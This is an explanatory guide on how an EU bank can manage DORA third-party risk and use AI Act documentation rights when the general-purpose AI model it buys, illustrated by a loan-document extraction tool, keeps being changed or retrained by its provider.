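# Managing third-party risk when a supplied AI model keeps being retrained

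## How a supplied AI model changes, and who answers for it

Third-party risk is the risk a firm takes on when it depends on another company for part of its service. Banks and insurers have long faced it with data centres, payment processors and software suppliers. Many now also buy access to general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks and fit into many products. "Foundation model" means nearly the same thing. The model provider, the company that trains and offers the model, keeps changing it after the customer has signed.

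BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a non-binding guide from the German financial supervisor, illustrates how widely the sector uses AI. Lenders use it to help staff examine annual accounts, and fund managers use it to summarise analysts' reports. Insurers use it to answer customers, estimate risks and pay small claims automatically.

The running example is an imaginary mid-sized bank in the EU that offers consumer loans. Applicants upload payslips, bank statements and letters from other lenders. The bank's software sends these documents to a GPAI model, which the bank buys through a cloud platform, and the model returns figures for monthly net income, outstanding debts and monthly repayments. A fixed formula compares repayments with income, and a loan officer makes the decision. The bank wrote the model's instructions and the formula,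 but it did not build the model and holds no copy of it. Its contract is with the cloud platform, and it may have no contract with the model provider.

### What happens when the bank uses the model

The bank reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. Each request carries the name of a model, the bank's instructions, the document and some settings. It goes to servers that the provider or the cloud platform runs. Software there cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score for every token that could come next. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out, the software then picks token *i*, with score *zᵢ*, with probability

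P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The scores come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. According to BaFin, the provider does that training on large datasets; the customer can train the model further, at a high cost in computing.

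Because the choice is partly random, the same model can give two slightly different answers for the same payslip. Lowering the temperature does not remove all of this variation because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, the scores themselves fluctuate depending on which other requests the server processes in the same batch and which processor handles them. Their definition of a change allows for this noise by counting two services as the same only if they give the same distribution of answers for every prompt. One odd answer therefore proves little, but if the model used to mistake gross pay for net pay once in a thousand payslips and now does so once in fifty, something has changed.

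A bank may get a model through a cloud platform rather than directly from its developer. According to the *Changelog*, OpenAI's public log of changes to its API, the company's models have been available through the cloud platform Amazon Bedrock since 1 June 2026, but the supported models and features vary by region. A notice that OpenAI writes for its direct customers may therefore not describe exactly what a bank on Bedrock receives.

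### What can change behind the API

The provider can change any of several parts of the model without changing the name the bank uses to request it. Only some of these changes involve new training data.

| Part | What the provider does | New training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: new pre-training | Trains a new model on a very large collection of text, images and other material | Yes, usually a new or extended collection |
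| Weights: further training | Trains an existing model on more examples or ratings, often to adjust how it answers | Yes |
| Weights: fine-tuning | Trains a model on a smaller set for a particular purpose; a customer can sometimes do this too | Yes, though often little |
| Numerical precision | Stores the weights with fewer digits ("quantization"), so that the model runs more cheaply | No |
| System prompt | Edits the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | No |
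| Safety filters | Alters the checks that block or change requests and answers | Not for the main model; a filter that is itself a model may need some |
| Serving software and hardware | Replaces the code or the processors that run the model | No |

When a model is trained on new data, the hardest thing for the bank to find out for itself is what the data contained, and even a little fine-tuning on one subject can affect answers on another. The bank also needs to watch for changes other than retraining. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fixed a small bug by updating GPT-5.4's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers the model can process. It said that some uses might see better quality and that customers needed to do nothing. The image encoder matters to a bank that sends in scanned payslips. OpenAI did not say in the notice whether the fix involved any training.

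In a notice of 3 February 2026, OpenAI said it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing the model or its weights. Unchanged weights rule out retraining, but the model's answers could still have changed. Chauvin and colleagues count new serving software and hardware among the changes that can shift a model's output.

Providers have ordinary reasons for these changes, such as speeding up the service or blocking a newly discovered "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. Chauvin and colleagues add that some might quietly serve a quantized version to save money, or a lighter model at busy times, though they accuse nobody of doing so. They do cite documented cases of changed system prompts. On three occasions in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt for users of X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a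 bad update for the third. Grok on X is a consumer product, so the company writes the system prompt. A bank that calls a model through an API normally writes most of its own instructions, so it is less exposed to this problem.

Changes to default settings are easier to overlook. GPT-5 used a medium level of reasoning unless the customer chose otherwise, while GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, used none by default. A bank that switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without setting the level would have compared the models at different levels of reasoning, and might have mistakenly attributed the result to training.

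### Pinned versions and aliases

A pinned version is a dated model release that the provider says it will serve unchanged until retiring it. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version without any action by the customer.

An OpenAI audio update shows how a supplied model can change without any change to the customer's code. On 15 December 2025, the company released a new dated version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, a model that turns speech into text. On 13 January 2026, it pointed the undated name to that version, so customers whose software used the undated name got a different model that day. Those who wanted the old model could still request it by its full name, which ends in 2025-03-20. Customers who noticed the December release had 29 days to compare the two versions before the switch.

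Other aliases change more often. "chat-latest" appeared in May 2026 and had received new versions on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. OpenAI recommends a different model for production use. A name with a version number may still be an alias rather than a pinned name. For example, "gpt-5.6" points to a model called GPT-5.6 Sol.

A pinned version is the obvious choice for the loan example. OpenAI's compatibility policy, in a copy on the developer site Apidog, also recommends pinned versions, together with the customer's own tests, and warns that identical instructions may work differently on the next version. The policy classes changes in a model's behaviour between dated versions as "backwards-compatible", meaning that they should not break a customer's software. If the loan software keeps running, a change could therefore count as compatible even though the model no longer treats a Christmas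 bonus as one-off income.

A pinned version is available only until the supplier shuts it down, which can happen soon. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company gave notice on 8 May 2026 that it would shut down two chat models on 10 August. Chauvin and colleagues also observe that customers rely on a pinned name to mean a constant model but have had no practical way to verify it. The researchers found dozens of suspected changes when they monitored commercial APIs.

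### What "continuously retrained" usually means

The weights of a commercial general-purpose AI (GPAI) model normally stay fixed while it serves customers, so it doesn't learn from each request. The provider trains the next model separately and supplies it as a new release. That training may use customers' data if the contract permits it. A model that learns while in use is still possible. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, which BaFin quotes, includes systems that adapt after they go into operation, so a bank should ask the provider whether its model does this and get the answer in writing.

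Customers mostly face a rapid series of releases, with smaller changes under existing names in between. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 by 9 July 2026, at intervals of four to fourteen weeks. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Models* page listed four models from the next generation, with knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data ends) between 30 April and 1 June 2026. The different cutoffs suggest that the models were not all trained on the same data, but a customer can learn almost nothing from them about what the data contains.

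Separate releases are much better for the bank than a model that learns live. The bank can test a fixed version, approve it and keep it for a while. A model that learned live would start to drift from the tested version as soon as the bank approved it.

### The two EU laws

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU regulation on how financial firms manage their dependence on information and communication technology (ICT). It has applied since 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). It aims to ensure that banks, insurers, investment firms and others can withstand, respond to and recover from ICT disruptions and threats (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*). Firms must manage ICT risk, report major incidents, test their systems and control risks from suppliers, which DORA calls ICT third-party service providers. The EU's financial supervisory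 authorities can also oversee the most critical suppliers directly. BaFin treats an AI model as an ICT asset, like any other software, so it applies DORA's risk-management rules to AI models even though DORA is not a law about AI.

The AI Act regulates AI itself, across all sectors, so that companies develop and use it safely. It places duties on those who supply models, on downstream providers, who build AI systems that integrate those models, and on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The bank in the example is a deployer, and because it built the extraction tool itself, it may also be a downstream provider. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a GPAI model must document certain information and give it to authorities or downstream providers,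 adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Stricter rules for the main list of "high-risk" uses will apply from 2 December 2027, after an amendment postponed them, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Whether the bank's tool counts as credit assessment is debatable, because the model only reads figures off documents, but the credit decision rests on those figures.

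### Full responsibility, partial evidence

Article 28(1)(a) of DORA, in the text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2022), provides that firms that buy ICT services "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for their obligations under DORA and the rest of financial services law. EIOPA's *3501* (2026), a published answer from the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, adds that a firm cannot delegate this responsibility. The question came from a firm whose telecoms supplier doubted that DORA's contract rules applied, because the supplier was already subject to the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2. EIOPA replied that being subject to NIS2 made no difference. It did not discuss the AI Act, but a model provider that cited its AI Act duties as a reason to refuse a bank's questions would be making much the same argument as the telecoms supplier.

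Suppose the bank rejects any loan that would take an applicant's repayments above 35% of net income. An applicant earns €3,400 a month gross and €2,400 net, already repays €600 a month, and asks for a loan that would add €300. The correct ratio is 900 / 2,400, or 37.5%, so the bank should reject the loan. After an update, the model starts to return gross instead of net pay for one common payslip layout. The ratio becomes 900 / 3,400, about 26%, and the bank approves the loan. The API responded on time, the answer had the right format, and the provider may well have met every service level in the contract. But the bank has lent to someone who failed its own affordability test, and its supervisor will question the bank about it.

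To answer them fully, the bank would want to know what changed in the model and why. The provider has the training data, the record of the training run and its own test results, while the bank has its loan files, its instructions and any tests it ran itself. The bank could ask for more, but it often has little bargaining power. The EU's legislators acknowledged in recital 28, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), that financial firms often struggle to negotiate terms that fit their regulatory duties, and to enforce access and audit rights even when the contract grants them.

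Under Article 28(1)(b) of DORA, a firm manages supplier risk in proportion to the nature, scale, complexity and importance of its dependence, so a tool that drafts internal emails needs far less scrutiny than one that feeds credit decisions. This affects how much work the firm must do, but it shifts none of the responsibility to the supplier. BaFin's guide similarly advises firms to consider retraining and changes to a model's structure in the risk assessment before they sign with a cloud provider, even where the provider makes every change itself. It also lists unannounced changes to third-party models among the difficulties of testing AI.

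## Classifying the model service under DORA and mapping its suppliers

The bank's obligations under DORA depend on whether the model is an ICT service and whether that service supports a critical or important function, one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances, services or compliance. The bank must settle both questions before it signs the contract. It must then identify the companies that help supply the service and enter them in a register that its supervisor can ask to see.

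### Is the model an ICT service?

Article 3(21) of DORA (EUR-Lex) defines ICT services as digital and data services provided to users through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". A model behind an API easily fits this definition, since the bank sends documents to someone else's servers every working day and gets figures back. A consultancy that ran a model once over old loan files and delivered a spreadsheet would be harder to classify, because its service isn't ongoing.

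The European Commission set out its view of what counts as an ICT service under DORA on 22 January 2025, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *European Commission clarifies definition of ‘ICT services’ under DORA* (2025). In its answer, which appears as EIOPA's *DORA030*, the Commission reads the definition broadly and leaves each firm to assess its own services, but excludes regulated financial services that one financial firm supplies to another. For example, a bank need not treat a payment company's regulated payment service as an ICT service, even if the company screens transfers with an AI model as part of that service. If the company sold the screening model separately, the bank would have to treat the model as an ICT service.

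Few model providers are regulated financial firms, so the exception rarely applies to a bought-in model. Its scope is also unclear. Freshfields' *ICT services amongst financial entities* (2025) points out that the Commission did not define "financial services" or settle whether a service counts as regulated when a statutory exemption means the supplier needs no licence. The Commission adds that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority. Where the exception does apply, it removes only the rules on third-party risk, and the firm's other DORA duties remain.

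### Does it support a critical or important function?

Under Article 3(22), a function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. A function also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its authorisation or with financial services law.

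Both tests concern the function, so the bank has to classify each use of a model separately. One model may read loan documents in one department and draft internal emails in another. EIOPA's *DORA019* explains that DORA does not define "function" because firms need the flexibility to follow their own organisation. A function can be an activity, service, process or operation, and support functions count too.

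This flexibility lets a bank influence the classification by how it defines its functions. If it lists "document intake" as a separate function, it can argue that a few hours without it would harm nobody, but if it lists "affordability assessment", reading the documents is clearly part of that function. The broader function is more honest here, because the model's figures go directly into the ratio that the loan officer relies on.

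"Defective" is the important word for an AI model. Suppose the bank handles 200 applications a day, and the model has started to return gross pay for a payslip layout used in 5% of them. That makes 10 wrong ratios a day, or 300 over 30 working days, with no downtime. Some of the 300 applicants would have got the same decision anyway, but the bank would not have checked affordability properly for any of them. A one-day outage would only leave staff with 200 sets of documents to read by hand. A bank that considers only how long it could manage without the model may therefore classify the function wrongly.

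The bank should classify the function as critical or important, even though a loan officer has the final say. BaFin contrasts AI in critical or important functions with self-service assistants that people fully supervise and that play no part in decisions. The extraction tool contributes to the lending decision, and an officer who sees only the ratio cannot tell when the income figure behind it is wrong.

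The main duties build up as follows:

| Classification | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Not an ICT service | Manage the ICT risk of any software it runs, but without DORA's third-party rules |
| ICT service, no critical or important function | Enter the contract in the register; assess the risks, the supplier and any conflicts of interest before signing; agree basic terms on the service description, locations, data protection and return, service levels, help with incidents, and termination |
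| ICT service that supports a critical or important function | Do all of that, and also tell the supervisor about the planned contract in good time; prepare an exit strategy; agree measurable performance targets, audit rights, contingency plans and the supplier's cooperation in simulated attacks; assess and record subcontractors |

The classification can change during the contract. A bank might test the tool on closed loan files, where an error harms nobody, and later connect it to live applications. If a function becomes critical or important, Article 28(3) requires the firm to inform its supervisor in a timely manner. The contract would also need the stricter terms, which are easier to obtain before the bank depends on the tool.

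### Four ways to obtain a model

A bank can obtain a model directly from its provider, through a cloud platform, inside other software, or by running it itself. The contracts determine the exact roles, but they usually look like this:

| Route | The bank's contract is with | Possible subcontractors | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The model provider | A company that hosts the provider's servers | The model provider |
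| Cloud platform | The cloud platform | The model provider | The model provider, the platform or both, depending on who runs the model |
| Model inside bought software | The software vendor | The model provider, and any cloud platform in between | The vendor, by switching models or editing instructions; the model provider, by updating the model |
| Open weights that the bank runs | Nobody, if the download is free; a cloud company, if the bank rents servers | Usually none for the model itself | The bank |

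If the bank uses the model through a cloud platform, it needs to find out who operates the model. The platform may pass each request to the model provider's servers, where the provider can change the weights, the filters and the serving software. Or the platform may run its own copy of the weights. The provider then decides what goes into a new release, but the platform decides when to install it and can change the software around it. The model's name in the bank's code may be the same in both cases.

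"Open weights" are weights that a developer publishes for others to download and run. A bank that downloads them for free and runs them on its own hardware probably has no third-party arrangement to register, since no company provides it with an ongoing service. If it rents cloud servers to run the model, it has an arrangement for the servers.

It is less clear whether a paid licence with updates and support counts as an ICT service. In April 2024 someone asked the European Banking Authority whether licensing software for use on a firm's own premises is an ICT service. The authority rejected the question that July because it was already preparing an answer to a more general one, DORA030. That answer did not mention licences. The best indication comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024), which contains the templates for the register. Its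 list of ICT service types includes software licensing, described as the provision of software run on premises. A bank that pays for such a licence would be wise to register it.

### What BaFin's guidance covers

BaFin published its guide on 18 December 2025, mainly for banks and insurers that must follow DORA's full rules on ICT risk management. The guide does not cover firms under DORA's simplified regime. It draws partly on conversations with financial firms, and BaFin may revise it as technology and regulation change.

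BaFin states that the guide defines no supervisory expectations and is not a binding interpretation of DORA. Law-firm summaries can make it sound stricter. For example, Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) says that firms "must" fully embed AI systems into their existing frameworks. The DORA articles the guide cites do bind the bank, so the bank has to check which of the guide's sentences restate the law and which describe practices that other firms have found useful.

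BaFin regards an AI system as a combination of hardware, software and infrastructure that contains a complex mathematical model. Since it treats the model as a software asset, the bank should inventory the model, control access to it and manage its changes as it would for any other program. But BaFin's guide doesn't cover the model's mathematical method, the data behind it, its development or its validation. It mentions hallucinations (convincing but false statements by a model) only as a problem not directly related to ICT. It also notes that DORA protects data integrity but has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as accuracy or representativeness.

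In its guide, BaFin recommends that firms design their own tests for each use of generative AI, but it does not specify how accurately the model in the loan example must read payslips. The bank needs other rules, such as those on lending, to set that standard.

In a case study of an office assistant, BaFin compares three kinds of infrastructure. They differ in where the data go, and a "tenant" here means a customer's own separate area within a cloud:

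- **On the firm's premises.** The firm runs the model on its own hardware and all data stay inside. It has full control but also carries all the risk, and it needs skilled staff, regular maintenance and enough computing capacity. With open-source software, it also has to watch for malicious code and for components that nobody maintains any more.
- **In the firm's own cloud tenant.** The data go to the cloud but stay within the tenant. BaFin sees the main risk as dependence on the model's operator, unless the firm uses an open-source model.
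- **In the cloud, outside the firm's tenant.** This typically happens when a firm calls a cloud provider's model through an API, or when standard software calls an assistant, perhaps without the user's knowledge. The main risk is that data leave the tenant and reach the model's supplier. BaFin suggests contract terms and technical limits, such as a filter that checks whether the input is confidential.

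The bank's extraction tool belongs to the last group. Payslips and bank statements leave the tenant with each request, and a filter that blocked confidential documents would block them all. So the bank will have to rely more on its contract and on removing details the model does not need, such as names and account numbers.

### When the subcontracting rules reach the model provider

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), in force since 22 July 2025, adds rules for subcontractors, but only for ICT services that support critical or important functions. A model provider behind a cloud seller is in scope if it supplies an ICT service to the seller and that service supports such a function, or a material part of it. In the loan example, the model does the reading, so its importance to the function is hard to dispute, but it remains unclear whether the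 provider supplies an ICT service.

The model provider clearly counts as a subcontractor if it runs the model on its own servers and the cloud platform passes on the requests. If the platform runs its own copy, the provider may have supplied only a licence, and it is uncertain whether that makes it a subcontractor. The bank should still ask for the subcontracting terms, since the provider trains every new version and the platform could not easily replace it. The bank may also have had to accept the model provider's own terms when it switched on the model. If the provider promises in those terms to supply the service to the bank, it is a direct supplier, and DORA's ordinary contract rules apply to it.

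The regulation places its duties on the bank, and they reach the model provider through a chain of contracts. Before signing, the bank must be satisfied that the platform can identify the relevant subcontractors and supply the information needed to assess them. The subcontractor must grant the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as the platform does. The bank's contract must make the platform responsible for the subcontracted service and require it to give the bank notice of material subcontracting changes and a chance to object.

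This standard is demanding for a bank with little bargaining power. The Commission acknowledges in the recitals that firms may have limited ability to get information from subcontractors, but under Article 3 a firm may still sign only if it has found that all the conditions are met. Article 3 makes no exception for a popular model whose provider refuses inspections. The bank may use the platform's own assessment of the provider, but it remains responsible for the result.

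### The register of information

Article 28(3) of DORA requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and to mark those that support critical or important functions. The firm must report on new contracts at least once a year and give its supervisor the full register on request. The EU authorities also use the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly.

The European Commission's template has fifteen tables, linked by a reference number for each contract, codes for the firms and suppliers, an identifier for each function, and the type of ICT service. In the supply-chain table, the direct supplier always has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and the subcontractor's own supplier has rank 3.

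A bank generally lists subcontractors in its register only if they "effectively underpin" a service for a critical or important function, meaning that disruption to their part would impair the service's security or continuity. If the bank used the same cloud model only to draft internal emails, it would normally list the platform but not the model provider. However, where the direct supplier belongs to the bank's group, the bank must always record the first subcontractor outside the group.

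A completed extract for the loan tool might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the register | Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Identifier, name and licensed activity | F7, affordability assessment for consumer loans, lending |
| Functions | Critical or important | Yes; wrong figures could put the bank in breach of its lending duties |
| Functions | Recovery time objective | 24 hours |
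| Contracts | Reference and direct supplier | C-0412, cloud platform |
| Contracts | Type of service | S18, platform as a service |
| Contracts | Data | Stored and processed in Ireland; high sensitivity |
| Contracts | Level of reliance | Material |
| Supply chain | Rank 1 | Cloud platform |
| Supply chain | Rank 2 | Model provider, which supplies the cloud platform |
| Assessment | Ease of replacing the supplier | Medium complexity |
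| Assessment | Last audit | 9999-12-31 |
| Assessment | Exit plan | Yes |
| Bank's own additions | Model | Full dated name; pinned version |
| Bank's own additions | Who can change it | Model provider trains new versions; cloud platform runs the model |

The list of service types has no category for AI models. "Platform as a service" seems the best fit, because the bank builds its own tool on top of the model, though "software as a service" is defensible. Whichever the bank picks, it must use the same type for every company in that chain. The audit date in these entries is the official code for "no audit performed". A supplier's security certificate does not count as an audit, so a bank that has only collected certificates must enter this date.

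Each company also needs an identification code. A company outside the EU must have a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code, and the bank must make sure through the cloud platform that the model provider has a valid one. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2025) revised the instructions on code types, so a bank that set up its register from the original text should check the code-type column.

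The "level of reliance" scale measures only the effect of a disruption to the service. Staff could read documents by hand for a while, so the bank enters "material" rather than "full" reliance. The supervisor cannot learn about the 300 wrong ratios from this entry.

The bank added the last two rows because the official tables have no column for a model's name or version. Without them, no entry would change if the bank moved from a pinned version to an alias, or to a new model from the same provider. The Commission allows firms to add information that helps them manage risks or contracts, and the version is the obvious addition for a supplied model.

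### When ordinary software starts to use a model

A software update can make the supplier map wrong even without a new contract. BaFin warns that it can be hard to tell during testing whether an application calls an outside AI model through an API, and that such a call can turn software planned without AI into an AI system.

Suppose the bank had instead bought a conventional document reader, which finds net pay in a fixed place on each known payslip layout and sends unknown layouts to staff. In a routine update, the vendor starts sending unknown layouts to an outside GPAI model. The screen looks the same, and staff have fewer documents to process by hand. But these applicants' payslips now go to another company, perhaps in another country, and that company can change how the software reads them.

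The bank does not have to reconsider whether the software is critical, because the software already supported the affordability assessment. It needs a new rank 2 entry for the model provider, and a rank 3 entry if the provider relies on another company to host the model. It also has to check whether its contract allows the vendor to subcontract this work. If not, the subcontracting regulation entitles the bank to a contract term that lets it terminate.

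How the bank could detect the change depends on where the software runs. If it runs on the bank's own servers, a code scan or a log of outgoing connections may reveal the call. If the vendor hosts it, the request leaves from the vendor's servers and doesn't appear in the bank's logs. The bank then has to ask the vendor before each release whether any feature sends data to an outside model and, if so, which model and who runs it.

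## What the AI Act entitles a firm to know about the model

Once the bank knows who provides its model, it can ask what went into the model. DORA affects the provider only through the bank's contracts, but the AI Act places duties on the provider directly, including a duty to give information to companies that build on its model.

### The four documents

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model's provider must produce four documents. The first is a technical file for authorities, covering how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The second is documentation for companies that intend to build AI systems on the model. The third is a copyright policy, which must include a way to find and respect the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data. The fourth is a public summary of the training content.

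The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a copy of the official text, lists the minimum contents of the authorities' file, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists those of the companies' documentation.

| Document | Required content on training data | Who may see it | When the provider must update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Type and origin of the data; how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it; number of data points and their main characteristics; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | It must keep the file up to date; no fixed interval |
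| Downstream documentation, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated it | Companies that build, or intend to build, an AI system on the model | It must keep the documentation up to date; no fixed interval |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Nothing on what the data contained; the policy covers copyright compliance, including opt-outs | Publication is optional | No interval |
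| Public summary, Article 53(1)(d) | A "sufficiently detailed summary" that follows the AI Office's template | Everyone | No interval in the Act; six months or sooner under the template, if training continues |

Annex XII covers training data in a single line, which applies only "where applicable". A provider might satisfy it with "web pages, licensed publications and synthetic text, with duplicates and unsafe material removed", from which the bank would learn nothing about payslips. But Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If the provider knows that its model confuses gross and net figures in tables, the bank can argue that the documentation must mention it. The provider may respond that Article 53 protects its trade secrets, but it would be hard to present a known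 weakness as a trade secret.

The Commission published the template for the public summary in July 2025. The provider lists the kinds of source it used (such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites and synthetic data), their rough sizes, and the largest web domains it scraped. A provider that keeps training the model on additional data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes it. At the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, a six-month-old summary could be several releases behind unless each release had its own summary.

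Article 53 does not require the provider to send updated documentation to companies that hold the old version. The bank should therefore ask for it after every release, since it could otherwise be relying on documents about a model it no longer receives. The provider may send a revised copy of the old documents rather than a new set. Whether that is enough depends on when a retrained model legally counts as a new one.

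### Who may ask for the documentation

Providers of AI systems who "intend to integrate" the model are entitled to the Annex XII documentation. A firm that is still choosing between models therefore qualifies, so the bank can request the documentation before it signs a contract.

Article 3(68) counts a company as a downstream provider whether it made the integrated model itself or gets it from someone else "based on contractual relations" (quoted in Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). A firm can be the provider of a system it builds only for its own use. The bank wrote the instructions for the loan tool, connected it to the model and put it into service, so it has a good claim to be a downstream provider as well as a deployer.

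Article 3(68) contains no exception for "simple API wrappers" that add no AI functionality of their own, but Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, read the definition as excluding them. A model provider might argue that the bank's system is such a wrapper. Even on their reading the bank should qualify, because they include companies that create AI systems in which a GPAI model performs a core function. A bank that gave staff a plain chat window to an unmodified model would have a weaker case.

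A bank that gets the model through a cloud platform has its contract with the platform, which raises another difficulty because the Act's definition of a downstream provider mentions contractual relations. But Article 53(1)(b) doesn't limit the duty to share information to the model provider's own customers, so the bank can reasonably ask the provider directly. The platform may answer faster, since it has a contract with both of them.

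If the bank buys a finished writing assistant, the vendor is the downstream provider and the bank is normally a deployer. The vendor can demand the Annex XII documentation, but the bank gets only what its contract with the vendor provides. The bank should therefore require the vendor to hold current documentation for the model inside the product, share what confidentiality allows, and answer questions about the rest.

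A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, doesn't have to produce the technical file or the downstream documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as posing "systemic risk". It must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary. The bank may find little written with the AI Act in mind. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million description pages, 73 million change records and a million discussions on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. They found only about 1,500 records that mentioned the Act, and the compliance statements among them mostly concerned who was responsible rather than how anyone complied. A provider can document a model well without mentioning the Act, but the paper also cites a study by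 Kapitsaki in which only 3.47% of 11,682 popular dataset pages described their source data.

The bank's supervisor may be able to see more than the bank can. National authorities can request the technical file, and the financial supervisor is normally the responsible authority for high-risk systems that banks use. It would have to keep what it read confidential.

It is less clear whether the bank can use Article 53 to get information it needs for DORA. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, downstream providers need a good understanding of models to meet their obligations "under this or other regulations", which would include DORA. Article 53 mentions only obligations under the AI Act. A recital helps interpret an article but creates no duty of its own, so the bank should link each question to the model's capabilities and limitations, which Article 53 covers.

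### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that model providers can sign to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published that July, deals with the documentation for authorities and for downstream providers. As Kyrychenko and colleagues summarise it, the chapter has three measures:

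- **Measure 1.1.** The signatory documents the model, keeps the documentation up to date, and retains earlier versions for ten years after placing the model on the market.
- **Measure 1.2.** The signatory publishes contact details for requests and gives downstream providers up-to-date information within 14 days of a request.
- **Measure 1.3.** The signatory controls the quality and integrity of the documentation and protects it from unwanted alteration.

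The Code's Model Documentation Form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, so a completed form contains much more than the bank will receive.

The 14-day limit is useful when a model changes on short notice. OpenAI left 29 days before switching its transcription alias. A customer that sent its request on the first day and got an answer on the fourteenth would have 15 days left to test the new version.

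The ten-year rule covers only the documentation, so the provider may delete the old model and its training data much earlier. The Code's signatories also promise downstream providers up-to-date information, which may not extend to earlier versions. The bank should save a dated copy of all documentation it receives, because otherwise it may be unable to show in 2030 what it knew about the model in 2026.

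Kyrychenko and colleagues name OpenAI and Google as examples of signatories. The Commission's first list, published in August 2025, also included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not commit to the 14-day deadline, and Meta declined to sign. The list can change, so the bank should check the current one before relying on the Code.

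Providers that don't sign the Code must still comply with Article 53, and Article 53(4) requires them to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The bank then has no fixed response time to cite. Signing the Code does not prove compliance. Article 53(4) lets providers "rely on" the Code until a European harmonised standard exists, but it grants a presumption of conformity only for such standards, contrary to what *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states about following the Code.

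### Tracing one wrong figure

Traceability means being able to show which model version, inputs, settings and approvals produced a given output. Suppose an auditor picks out a loan that the bank approved because the model had returned gross instead of net pay. The bank has the Annex XII documentation and the public summary for both the old and new model versions.

| The auditor's question | What the bank can learn from the documents |
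|---|---|
| Which version produced the figure? | The release date of each version; the bank's own logs have to show which one it called |
| Did the provider train the new version on different data? | Possibly, if the two sets of documents list different kinds or sources of data |
| Did the training data include payslips with this layout? | Almost certainly nothing |
| Had the provider's own tests found this error? | Only what the provider discloses about the model's limitations; the evaluation results are in the authorities' file |
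| Had the provider changed a filter or the serving software? | Probably nothing; Annex XII covers the versions of "relevant software", but only where applicable |

With good logs, the bank can trace the loan to a model version, but it cannot trace the error from that version to the training data. The auditor's fourth question may be the most awkward, because if the provider had seen the error in its own tests, the authorities could find out from the technical file but the bank that approved the loan could not.

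This may matter less under DORA than under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. DORA has no rules on whether training data is representative, as BaFin noted, so a record identifying the version, together with the bank's own tests, may be largely enough. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document how it works and show that it is accurate and robust. If the loan tool counts as high-risk, the bank will have to do this for a system whose main component it cannot inspect.

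### Is the information gap a flaw in the Act?

Punzi and colleagues, who work at three universities in Pisa and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, argue that the Act leaves downstream providers with too little information. They turned the high-risk rules into a checklist for an imagined recruitment system. The system uses a bought-in model to read CVs and score candidates, so its first step closely resembles that of the loan tool. One item is whether the company can see the whole computation, "including the subtasks performed by third-party components". A company that uses a closed model would have to answer no.

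They argue that the downstream provider of a high-risk system must rely on evidence held by another company to show that the system complies. It needs to know how the model was designed and trained, but that information is in the Annex XI file, which only authorities can request. Annex XII, they write, requires a "strict subset" of it. The Code of Practice largely keeps the same division, and trade secrets can further limit the information.

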